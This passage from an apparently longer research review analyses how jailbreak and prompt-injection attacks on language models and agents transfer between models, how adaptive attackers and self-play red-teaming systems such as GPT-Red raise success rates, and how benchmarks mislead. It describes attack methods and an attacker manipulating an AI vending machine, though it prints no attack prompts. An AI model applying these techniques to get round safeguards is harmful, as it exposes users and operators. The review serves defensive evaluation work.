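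A model can be a good source of transferable attacks without being robust in any useful sense. Only 17% of injections worked on Llama 4 Maverick, but it also completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks, so it may often have failed before an injection could take effect. Yet the injections that did work transferred to other models 70% of the time on average.

The choice of source model also changes the ranking. Across all 630 injections, Claude Sonnet 3.7 failed about half as often as DeepSeek-R1 (20% against 43%). On the 80 that worked on GPT-5, Claude failed on 72 and DeepSeek on 71. A benchmark made from GPT-5's failures would show the two models as about equally weak.

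Some of the overlap comes from the use of buttons on the webpage rather than from the persuasive text. Of the injections that worked, 77 of 80 on GPT-5 and 113 of 128 on Claude used a button instead of a link. In a controlled comparison of the same 35 injections on one task, buttons worked on three models 46% to 66% of the time and links 6% to 9%. If half of the 630 injections used buttons and the failures of GPT-5 and Claude were otherwise unrelated, the two models would share about 28 failures. They share 72, so buttons explain only part of the overlap.

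Korgul and colleagues suggest that an attacker could develop attacks on the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, because they wrote the injections in advance and didn't tune them on any of the six models. The competition is better evidence, because participants revised their attacks after seeing how a model responded.

### An earlier competition and a survey of jailbreaks

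*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in the same series, in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. More than 62,000 succeeded. The organisers selected 4,700 attacks, taking up to five for each combination of model and scenario, and evaluated them with a stricter automatic judge than the competition had used. They found the same direction of transfer, in that attacks that had broken robust models tended to work on weaker ones. The weaker models were vulnerable to attacks from nearly every source model. As expected, success rates were highest when attacks were tested on the model they had originally broken.

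These experiments all start with attacks that succeeded on the source model. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), instead counts every prompt that a method produced on a source, including those that failed there. It compares 13 jailbreak methods, using four models as sources and three others as targets. The methods' average success rates on the targets ranged from 3.7% to 43.4%.

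Xu, Hu and colleagues also divide each method's success on the target by its success on the source. A ratio above 1 means the attacks worked better on the target. Three methods averaged above 1, and the researchers suggest that prompts that fail on a well-defended source can still break a less well-defended target.

That explanation is plausible, but averaging the ratios exaggerates the effect. The DrAttack method succeeded only 2.5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the sources, so even modest success on a target gives a very large ratio. The last column below instead divides the average success rate on the targets by the average on the four sources, using rates published elsewhere in the survey.

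| Method | Average success on sources | Average success on targets | Published average ratio | Ratio of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrAttack | 26.1% | 11.4% | 2.62 | 0.44 |
| PAIR | 39.0% | 28.4% | 1.34 | 0.73 |
| Flip | 43.9% | 22.9% | 1.32 | 0.52 |

By this calculation, all three methods worked less well on the targets than on the sources. The published ratios mainly show that one source can dominate an average if almost no attacks work on it. The survey's transfer table also combines all the source-target pairs for each method, so it can't show which sources produced the most transferable attacks.

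### Attack strength and model similarity

The simplest explanation for the direction of transfer is that some attacks are stronger than others. If each attack had a fixed strength, each model had a fixed resistance, and an attack worked whenever its strength exceeded the model's resistance, then every attack that broke the most robust model would also break all the others. Many attacks that broke weak models would fail on robust ones.

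The measured matrices fit this fairly closely, but not completely. Nine of the 80 injections that worked on GPT-5 failed on DeepSeek-R1, whereas all 80 would have worked if only strength mattered. Models also have their own weaknesses, so an attack's success depends on how well it suits the target.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured both influences. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to each of 313 harmful requests and ran the resulting 10,329 prompts on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model answered each prompt ten times, and a judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how fully it gave the harmful help requested. A prompt's strength on the source model was its average score over the ten answers. A prompt succeeded on the target model if its highest score there was at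 least 0.5.

They measured similarity on harmless prompts, so that the models' refusals wouldn't affect it. Inside a language model, each prompt becomes a long list of numbers, called its representation. For each of 10,000 prompts, Angell and colleagues found the 100 others whose representations were closest to it in a given model. They then compared these neighbours between two models:

similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models ÷ neighbour pairs found in either model

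This measure is 1 if the models group the prompts identically and 0 if they have no neighbours in common. It can compare models even if their representations have different lengths.

For each pair of models, they calculated how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on the other (the target). They measured this as the probability that a prompt that worked on the target had been stronger on the source than a prompt that failed, where 50% is no better than guessing. Strength predicted success well for all highly similar pairs. It also did so for some dissimilar pairs, so similarity isn't necessary for transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

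Angell and colleagues averaged transfer in the two directions for each pair of models, and their similarity measure is the same in both directions. Similarity can therefore help explain which pairs share attacks, but not why attacks transfer more from a robust model to a weak one than in reverse, which must be due to differences in resistance.

### Making two models more alike

A correlation between similarity and transfer could have some other cause, such as similar safety training. To test this, Angell and colleagues used distillation, training a source model to imitate the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also trained the source on 5,120 of its own refusals of harmful requests, to preserve its existing safety behaviour. The training data included none of the target's answers to harmful requests.

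In three pairs of models from different families, the researchers trained the source model on the target model's answers. The largest change came from training Qwen-2.5 14B on answers from Gemma-2 27B, which raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. The other pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the source became more successful on the target. This held for an existing collection of prompts and for new attacks that the researchers optimised on the source before and after this training.

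This is better evidence than the correlation, but it covers only three pairs, and distillation changes more than similarity, possibly including which attacks count as strong on the source. Similarity rose early in training and then levelled off, and the changes in transfer didn't follow exactly the same pattern. Training the source on a third model's answers would be a useful further test. If transfer to the original target rose just as much, imitation of that target couldn't explain the increase.

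Training a model on a closed target model's answers to harmless questions can be enough to make it a better substitute for the target. A tester can do this deliberately to approximate an attack on the target. But in a cross-model test set, attacks from a model trained on the target's answers are less independent of the target than a reader would assume from the models' different names.

### Shared weights and model families

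Models that use the same weights should be especially similar. *JevOut* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four decision models, which choose from a list of options and give a probability for each. One was Jev, whose failures supplied the fixed texts in *DecisionRobust*. *JevOut* added natural-sounding background details that left the correct answer unchanged, and tuned them to push the source model towards a particular wrong option. These details redirected between 61.4% and 73.2% of each model's initially correct decisions.

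They then tried all the altered texts, including those that had failed on the source model, on the other models without further tuning. Transfer was strongest, in both directions, between two systems that use the same Qwen3 weights but present the options differently. Among the other pairs, 21.1% to 31.2% of the texts redirected the target to the same wrong option. Attacks can therefore depend heavily on the shared weights and still work when the model receives the question in a different form. The lower rates for the other pairs also show that transfer can look much smaller when researchers keep attacks that failed on the source.

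A shared family or developer is a looser connection. In the earlier agent competition, attacks transferred well between Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. In the later one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only other model whose attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time on Opus 4.5. But Sonnet was also one of the most robust models, so its attacks may have succeeded because they were strong, not because the models are related. Attacks from Claude Haiku 4.5, which belongs to the same family, succeeded at most 10% of the time on Opus.

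The matrix from Korgul and colleagues gives less support to a family effect. Injections that worked on GPT-5 succeeded less often on GPT-OSS-120B, which is from the same developer, than on Claude (81.2% vs. 90.0%), even though GPT-OSS-120B was more vulnerable to the injections overall. A developer can build its models in quite different ways, so knowing that two models share a developer is a poor substitute for measuring their similarity.

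### When participants reuse attacks

Transfer rates from a competition can be too high because participants reuse attacks across models. For example, a participant might find an attack that works on Gemini 2.5 Pro, then use the same text successfully on Opus 4.5. The organisers removed duplicates only within the same model and scenario, so the text can enter the pool as an attack on both models. When they later test the Opus attacks on Gemini, they include one that had already worked there.

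If 20 of a source's 40 attacks arrived this way and all 20 worked again on the other model, while half of the other 20 transferred independently, the measured transfer rate would be 75% instead of 50%. Dziemian and colleagues warn that this kind of reuse may have inflated their results, but they don't estimate by how much.

The problem is worse for models added late in a competition. In the earlier competition, attacks attributed to OpenAI's o3 transferred particularly well, but the organisers had added o3 near the end, after participants had spent weeks developing attacks on other models. Some of o3's apparent strength as a source may therefore come from attacks that people had already refined on those models.

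The attacks aren't independent either. In the later competition, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. One participant used nearly the same template for 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. A large number of attacks can therefore represent a few people's ideas, and the usual margins of error, which assume independence, will be too narrow.

The scenarios also differ between sources. In the main rounds, participants broke Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. If those 13 are easier to attack on every model, attacks found on Opus will transfer well even if their wording is no better than that of attacks found on other models. Comparing sources within the same scenarios would help separate the strength of an attack from the ease of its scenario.

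Reuse can't explain all of the transfer, because transfer also occurs in experiments that exclude reuse. Korgul and colleagues gave every model the same prepared injections, and Angell and colleagues did the same with jailbreaks. The models' failures therefore do overlap, but the 44% to 81% transfer rate for Opus's attacks probably overstates how often an attack developed only on Opus would work on other models.

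### Where transfer breaks down

Some kinds of attack transfer less well. Adv-RM (2025) attacked reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and found that the attacks transferred weakly or not at all from one reward model to another. A test set tuned on one reward model may therefore be a poor measure of another's robustness.

An attack that works on a language model in one agent may fail on the same model in another, because an agent also includes the software that gives the model its tools and passes it their results. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 language models on 40 long tasks, such as fixing software and managing files, using agent software that let the model enter one terminal command at a time. When they then tried attacks in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two widely used coding agents with more structured tools, only 22.4% of the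 successful attacks still worked.

Some of that loss may be due to chance. Nguyen and colleagues ran each combination of model, task and attack once in the main experiment, so some of the successful attacks would probably have failed on a second run in the original software. In the injection competition, up to half of the attacks on the most robust models failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model. Repeated runs in both kinds of software would show how much of the loss comes from the change. Until then, a source-target matrix measured in one agent program is weak evidence of how attacks transfer between the same models in another.

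## How much does the score change when the attacker adapts to the model under test?

Most published attack collections are older than the models people test on them. In an adaptive test, the attacker instead develops attacks against the model being tested, which makes the test self-generated. Success rates are often far higher for adaptive attacks than for fixed ones, although some published comparisons exaggerate the difference.

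### Why a fixed set flatters newer models

Attacks are usually included in a fixed test set because they worked on an earlier model. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how often such attacks work on other models. They had language models attack Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in simulated tasks such as sorting support tickets and reviewing papers, then replayed the inputs from 62 successful attacks three times against each of the three models. The attacks worked again on the model they had originally succeeded against in 67.2% of trials, but on the other two models in only 11.8%. A new model tested on a fixed set would face only attacks developed against other models, so it could fail far less often than those models without being any more robust.

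Developers may also have trained a newer model on the published attacks. The model can learn to refuse those prompts and close variants without getting much better at resisting other attacks.

Finally, a fixed set can miss the new model's own weaknesses because nobody searches for them. Suppose an old model has 100 weaknesses and a benchmark contains one working attack on each of 40 of them. The developer of the next model fixes those 40, leaves the other 60, and accidentally adds 20 new ones. The attack success rate on the benchmark falls from 100% to 0%, even though the new model still has 80 weaknesses.

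### Feedback and repeated attempts

Adaptive attackers get feedback, more attempts and more compute. Comparisons between fixed and adaptive tests usually change all three at once, so it is hard to tell what caused the higher score.

In the main experiment by Jain and colleagues, each of the three models attacked all three, including itself, in 21 scenarios. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the earlier replies, while the target treated each round as a new conversation. The experiment consisted of 945 contests.

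| Target | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues' ICML 2026 abstract gives a slightly higher range for 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%. Attack success was still rising at round 15, so a longer test would probably have found more failures.

Having 15 attempts helps even an attacker who learns nothing. If each attempt works independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

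1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 15, this is 14%, not far below the 16.8% for Gemini. The true effect of repetition is probably smaller, because some scenarios are easier to attack than others and repeated attempts add little where the attack almost never works. Still, the table alone can't show that feedback helped.

A separate experiment on three scenarios kept the number of attempts at 15 and changed only what the attacker could see. Attackers with access to their earlier attempts and the target's replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, and attackers without that access succeeded in none of 36. This is strong evidence that feedback matters in these scenarios, but it may matter less elsewhere because Jain and colleagues revised the scenarios during development so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds.

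The score also depends on whether the target remembers earlier rounds. In another experiment, attacks succeeded in 57.4% of contests when the target started afresh each round and in 31.5% when it could see the earlier rounds. Scores measured with a limit of 15 attempts are therefore not directly comparable if one test makes the attempts in a single conversation and another makes them in 15 separate ones.

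### Twelve defences that had looked almost unbreakable

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), the best-known comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks on language models, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, using either fixed attacks or general-purpose automated ones that they hadn't adapted to the defence. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

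| Kind of defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching above 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Filters that look for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor above 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| Checks based on hidden information | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, MELON 95% |

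Three of these defences were tested against the fixed attacks that come with AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks for agents. Those attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. All three rates rose above 95% when the attacker adapted.

The attackers had many chances to adapt. One of the automated methods made five attempts per session, ran 32 sessions for each test case, and trained the attacker on the results. Knowing how the defence worked also helped the attacker against MELON, where the success rate was 76% without that knowledge and 95% with full knowledge.

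Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it took, so they didn't limit computing. Their results therefore don't show that the defences are useless against a casual attacker, and the researchers accept that filters can block unsophisticated attacks. The percentages also can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests used different tasks and whichever attack seemed most promising for each defence. The researchers checked the successes by hand, so errors by an automatic judge are unlikely to explain the high rates.

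They also held a competition with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges, and people beat every challenge. The researchers compared people with an automated search on a subset of cases. The search succeeded 69% of the time, and the people collectively succeeded 100% of the time. A typical participant may still have done worse than the search. If 100 people each had a 5% chance of breaking a given case, at least one would succeed 99.4% of the time. The collective figure is still relevant to the safety of a public system, because many people can attack it and one who succeeds can share the attack with the rest.

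### Did the choice of cases inflate the gap?

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven existing defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against five fixed and six adaptive prompt injection attacks. On average, the most successful fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time, and the most successful adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks was 11.5 percentage points. The largest rise was for the PIGuard defence on Qwen3-4B, from 5.7% to 50.0%.

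But these rates come from different cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 AgentDojo cases, while the adaptive attacks, which are much more expensive, ran on only 40. He and colleagues chose those 40 because at least one simple fixed attack had already worked on them when the model had no defence. We would expect higher success rates on such cases even if the attacker didn't adapt.

We can estimate the size of this effect for PIGuard. It is a filter in front of an unchanged model, so it should fail only where the undefended model would also have failed. The fixed attack that worked best against PIGuard succeeded in 24 of the 420 cases with the filter and 108 without it. Suppose that all 40 adaptive cases came from those 108 and were otherwise typical of them. The expected fixed success rate on the 40 would then be

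24 ÷ 108 = 22%

The table gives the same estimate for the other two defences that did well against fixed attacks, using whichever fixed attack produces the highest value.

| Defence | Best fixed attack, all 420 cases | Estimated fixed rate on vulnerable cases | Best adaptive attack, 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 22% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 14% | 30.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 18% | 25.0% |

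The choice of cases could therefore explain about 16 of the 44 points for PIGuard, but probably not the rest. For MetaSecAlign it could explain most of the gap, since 18% and 25% of 40 cases are seven and ten cases. That estimate is also less certain because MetaSecAlign retrains the model, which may create failures that the original didn't have. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would take little extra work and would show how much of each gap comes from the choice of cases.

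Comparing defences within the 40 cases avoids this problem. Averaged over the six adaptive attacks, the success rate was 32.1% with no defence, 33.8% with PIGuard and 12.5% with MetaSecAlign. PIGuard gave no measurable protection against these attackers, although it had the lowest average success rate of the seven defences on the fixed set (3.3%). MetaSecAlign cut the success rate by more than half. The fixed set was therefore misleading about PIGuard, but much less so about MetaSecAlign.

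In each of the 40 selected cases, a simpler, fixed attack had already beaten the undefended model, yet the best adaptive attack succeeded in only 57.5% of them, missing 17. As with image classifiers, a failed adaptive attack doesn't prove that the target is robust, and replacing fixed attacks with adaptive ones can miss failures that the fixed ones would have found.

### Refusals and attempts in a test of Claude models

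*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, using 7,826 harmful requests. Some attacks disguised each request in one of six fixed ways. In the most successful adaptive attack, another language model wrote several versions of a request and revised the promising ones in up to three steps. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models found the reply harmful.

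| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, share of attempts | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| Fixed disguises, share of requests (at most) | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Adaptive search, share of requests | 8.5% | 5.0% |
| Adaptive search, share of attacks that got a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% |

The published comparison is between the first and third rows, which have different denominators. Each request counts six times in the first row, once per disguise, but only once in the third, even though the search can make several attempts. The second row puts the fixed attacks on the same basis as the third by assuming that each success was on a different request. With this adjustment, adaptive attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 about 8 times as often as fixed ones, rather than about 50 times.

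Feedback accounted for only part of the search's success. Against Fable 5, 247 of the 477 successes recorded during the search came in its first step, when the attacker had no earlier replies to learn from. Writing new prompts for each request, and being able to try more than one, was enough for those successes.

Across the adaptive search and a one-step persuasion attack, Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of attempts and Fable 5 to only 56.1%. Empty replies always count as safe, which complicates the comparison between the two models. Among attacks that got a reply, the adaptive search was about equally successful against both. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under this attack came mostly from declining to reply.

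The 5.0% still correctly measures how often the attacker obtained harmful material, because not replying does prevent harm. But a model can lower this figure by being cautious about every prompt, as it could in the *ASSERT* hint test, so the figure should be reported with a measure of usefulness. The last row doesn't compare the models on equal terms either, because they replied to different prompts. Against the persuasion attack, Fable 5 did much better even when only answered prompts are counted (0.7% versus 3.1%), so refusals don't explain its whole advantage.

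### How transferred and direct attacks compare at a fixed budget

Testers who lack the time or access to attack a large model directly sometimes tune attacks on a small one, then use them on the large one. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a gradient-based attack limited to ten steps, using requests from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two standard collections of harmful requests.

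| Attack tuned on | Tested on | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 99% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen3-8B | 15% | 6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B | 36% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 67% |

Ehghaghi and colleagues report no direct attack on Qwen3-8B, so the success rate of transferred attacks on it can't be compared with a direct rate for the same model. The closest comparison is Qwen3-4B, where direct attacks succeeded more than twice as often on HarmBench, and more than four times as often on JailbreakBench, as the transferred attacks did on Qwen3-8B. The larger model may be harder to break, which would make the real gap between direct and transferred attacks smaller. There is also some doubt about which model the attacks were transferred from, because the researchers name a different model, with 8 billion parameters, when describing the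 experiment but consistently name Qwen2.5-0.5B in the results.

Ten steps also take more computing on a larger model, roughly in proportion to its number of parameters. A step on a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 times as much as one on a model with half a billion. An attacker with a fixed amount of computing could therefore take many more steps on the small model, but that probably wouldn't close the gap, because the transferred success rate rose quickly in the first few steps and then levelled off.

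Two models can both fail within ten attempts, one on the first and the other on the tenth, and the usual success rate is the same for both. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the success rate against the total number of arithmetic operations. On this measure, however, a larger model looks more robust simply because it takes more computation to run. Reaching 50% success on HarmBench took 20 times as much computation on Qwen2.5-7B as on Qwen2.5-0.5B, but the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so most of the increase may come from its size. Reporting both the number of attempts and the computation avoids this confusion.

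Using more compute doesn't always make an attack stronger. Against Qwen3-4B, choosing at random among eight fixed templates succeeded 86% of the time within ten attempts, compared with 36% for the gradient attack, which used much more compute. An attack in which another model revised the prompts reached 98%. Old templates are therefore still a serious test for some small open models, even though similar ones almost never work on the Claude models.

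### What fixed sets are good for

With a fixed set, every model is tested on the same items, so the attacker can't be the reason two versions of a system get different scores. Anyone can repeat the test, and it costs little more than running the model. A high failure rate also shows that attacks already available to the public still work.

An adaptive score depends on the attacker's skill and effort as well as on the target. MetaSecAlign failed 96% of the time in tests by Nasr and colleagues, but at most 25% of the time in tests by He and colleagues on Qwen3-4B. Both studies used AgentDojo, and the later one took its search settings from the earlier one. But their test cases differed, so the two rates are weak evidence of which attacker was better.

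Success rates vary widely between attacks even when the target and the cases stay the same. The six adaptive attacks used by He and colleagues succeeded between 17.5% and 57.5% of the time against the undefended Qwen3-4B. The most successful attack was allowed 200 attempts per case, while another was allowed 260 and succeeded only 35.0% of the time, so attacks with the same attempt limit may still differ in strength.

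The choice of attacker can also change a ranking. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) asked models harmful questions and had a judge model rate each answer from 0 (safe) to 1 (dangerous). They then used three automatic methods to rewrite the models' standing instructions, aiming for more dangerous answers.

| Average danger score | Qwen3 8B | Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
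|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| MIPROv2 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| GEPA | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| SIMBA | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.77 |

With fixed instructions, Qwen looks safer than Llama. With GEPA the two are about equal, and with the other two methods Qwen is clearly more dangerous. Claude has the lowest score in every row, but its score under adaptation ranges from 0.10 to 0.35. (These are average ratings rather than success rates, and ordinary users usually can't change a model's standing instructions.)

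Adaptive scores are especially hard to compare over time, because testers want to use the best attacker available. When Franco later added Claude Fable 5.1, the adaptive search had a success rate of 8.8%, up from 5.0% for Fable 5, but the attacker was also a newer model. Fable 5.1 may be less robust, the attacker may be better, or both. Testing Fable 5 again with the new attacker would help separate these explanations. Even an unchanged attacker can give an unfair comparison if a developer has trained one of the models against it.

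An adaptive attacker can also exploit mistakes by the judge. Fixed attacks can produce judging errors too, but an adaptive attacker can keep changing its attack until it finds one. In one example from Ehghaghi and colleagues, the attacker changed a request about illegal downloads into a harmless question about sharing open-source software, and the judge still marked the answer as unsafe. In the tests of Claude models, the panel of five judges confirmed only 54% to 60% of the successes that the adaptive search recorded against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

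Saving the attacks from an adaptive test makes part of the test repeatable. Other researchers can replay them, check the judge's decisions and see whether a later version of the same model still fails. Testing a different model requires a new search, preferably with more than one attacker. In the main experiment by Jain and colleagues, three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker, using three times as many contests.

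## What does a low attack rate mean when the same attacker was used in training?

Developers use adaptive attackers to train models as well as to test them. They use the attacker to find attacks that succeed, then train the model to resist those attacks. If they then measure robustness with the same attacker, the score can be too high because the model was trained on that attacker's attacks. Datasets such as ANLI have the opposite problem, because they were built from a model's failures and that model's score on them was therefore too low.

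### How self-play works

In self-play training, an attacker and a defender improve by competing with each other. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, one language model plays both roles. Each round starts from a short request, either harmful or harmless but similar in form, and goes as follows:

1. As the attacker, the model rewrites the request. A harmful request should become harder to recognise, and a harmless one should look suspicious.
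2. As the defender, the same model answers the rewritten request. Neither role sees the other's private reasoning.
3. A judge model decides whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.
4. The attacker earns a reward if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. The defender earns a reward for avoiding these mistakes.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model using the rewards from both roles.

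Without the harmless requests, the defender could win every round by refusing everything. The attacker is also rewarded for preserving each request's original intent, so the defender keeps receiving both harmful and harmless requests.

The researchers prove that if this game reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, the defender would answer every prompt safely. In the proof, the judge scores each exchange from −1 to 1, with unsafe answers below 0 and a bare refusal at exactly 0. The defender could score 0 by refusing everything, so its average at equilibrium must be at least 0. If any prompt still drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could push the average below 0 by sending only that prompt, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

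The proof covers prompts that the attacker never wrote, but it assumes that the attacker would find any prompt that helped it. A real attacker tries only a small part of what people can write. Its success rate can fall because the defender has become safe or because the attacker has stopped finding new attacks, and the rate alone doesn't show which. The proof also defines "safe" as whatever the judge model rates as safe. The researchers accept that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

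### What the defender's final score measures

The attacker usually writes new prompts for the final test instead of reusing those from training, so the defender is like a student taking a new exam set by the teacher who wrote all the practice papers. A low attack rate shows that the defender can handle this attacker's style, but other attackers may have different styles.

Suppose that a share s of outside attacks resemble those of the training attacker. Then

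outside failure rate = s × failure rate on familiar attacks + (1 − s) × failure rate on unfamiliar attacks

A test with the training attacker measures only how often the model fails on familiar attacks. If the model fails on 0.05% of familiar attacks and 8% of unfamiliar ones, and 60% of outside attacks are familiar, it fails on 3.23% of outside attacks overall. Reducing the failure rate on familiar attacks to zero would lower the overall rate only to 3.20%.

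A more varied attacker makes s larger, which is a good argument for self-play. In *Chasing Moving Targets*, an attacker trained against a fixed defender ended up using a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns. The self-play attacker's prompts were 17.8% more diverse, measured by similarity in meaning.

The researchers also tested the defenders on 14 safety benchmarks from outside the game. They used five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Self-play made the models more robust than training on a fixed set of attacks did. Among models that already had ordinary safety training, self-play cut attack success by up to 95%. These results are better evidence of general robustness than the defender's score against its own attacker.

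### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes self-play on a much larger scale. Training the attacker model, GPT-Red, took about as much compute as some of the company's largest post-training runs. GPT-Red trained against a varied group of defender models that were learning at the same time. It earned a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and completing their original task. Each scenario specified what GPT-Red could control, such as part of a file, a banner on a webpage or the output of a tool.

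GPT-Red is separate from the models OpenAI releases, so the public doesn't get a model trained to attack. The single model in *Chasing Moving Targets* takes less compute to train, but it learns both to attack and to defend.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on unfamiliar scenarios using a copy of the injection competition described by Dziemian and colleagues. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts on either side, so part of the difference may be due to GPT-Red making more attempts.

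GPT-Red also attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It developed its attacks on a simulation, then used them on the real machine and achieved all three of its goals: getting the machine to cut the price of an expensive item, order another item to sell far too cheaply, and cancel a customer's order. These results show that GPT-Red is a strong attacker outside its training scenarios.

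OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. After this training, Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which a user tries to override the instructions the model is supposed to follow. Sol was tested in environments that were new to it, but against the same attacker used in its training.

The order of training also favoured GPT-5.6. GPT-Red and its original defenders had improved together, whereas GPT-5.6 trained against GPT-Red after it had stopped learning. Training GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 would show whether the failure rate stays low once the attacker can adapt.

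Even against GPT-Red, the 0.05% average doesn't rule out a much higher success rate for one type of attack. An early version of GPT-Red found a type of direct attack that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. OpenAI reports that this type now works on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time, though the true figure could be far lower.

### Why developers train on their own attacks

OpenAI uses an automated attacker in training mainly because of scale. Human red-teaming takes a long time to organise, and people can't produce enough varied attacks for training. An automated attacker can produce them in large numbers, and developers can make it stronger as their models improve.

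OpenAI found that earlier automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. Self-play discourages repetition because an attack stops earning rewards once the defenders learn to resist it.

Training can also make a model harder to attack by making it less capable or more likely to refuse legitimate requests, but OpenAI reports that neither happened with GPT-5.6. Training on known attacks is sensible, since leaving a known weakness in place would expose users to it. The problem arises when the developer also uses the same attacker to show how robust the model has become.

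### GPT-5.6 on outside attacks

Nine days after OpenAI announced GPT-Red, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported results for GPT-5.6 on attacks from another source. The benchmark comes from Gray Swan, the security company behind the injection competition. It contains 1,130 attacks that people had developed in 28 new scenarios and that transferred well between models. With 15 attempts, an attacker using them would break GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time and the previous model, GPT-5.5, 20.8% of the time.

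These results and the 0.05% failure rate measure different things, because Gray Swan's attacks are indirect and the 0.05% covers direct injections. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes tests of both kinds. In the indirect tests, 3.77% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

The number of attempts explains most of the remaining difference. OpenAI divides successful attacks by all attempts, while the 20.0% figure is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. With a single attempt, Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against Sol 3.1% of the time, which is the figure comparable to OpenAI's 3.77%. The two may be close by coincidence, because the scenarios and software differ and the Gray Swan set contains only attacks selected for their success.

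Anthropic competes with OpenAI, which is a reason to read its comparison carefully. However, it tested the Claude models without additional safeguards and the other companies' models through their public services, which may have had such safeguards. Those would favour OpenAI's models. OpenAI later published a higher failure rate for Sol, 27.0%, on a larger version of the benchmark.

Sol's lack of improvement over GPT-5.5 is more informative than its score. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's success rate fell with each successive model, yet Sol and GPT-5.5 were almost equally vulnerable to the outside attacks. With only 28 scenarios, the benchmark could have missed a moderate improvement. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.5 on attacks from precursors of GPT-Red, so this comparison can't show the total benefit of such training. It suggests only that the latest round of training added little protection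 against these outside attacks.

The three GPT-5.6 models also rank in opposite orders on the two tests. Sol is the most expensive of the three, followed by Terra and then Luna.

| Attack success | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's indirect injections, per attempt | 3.77% | 3.32% | 2.94% |
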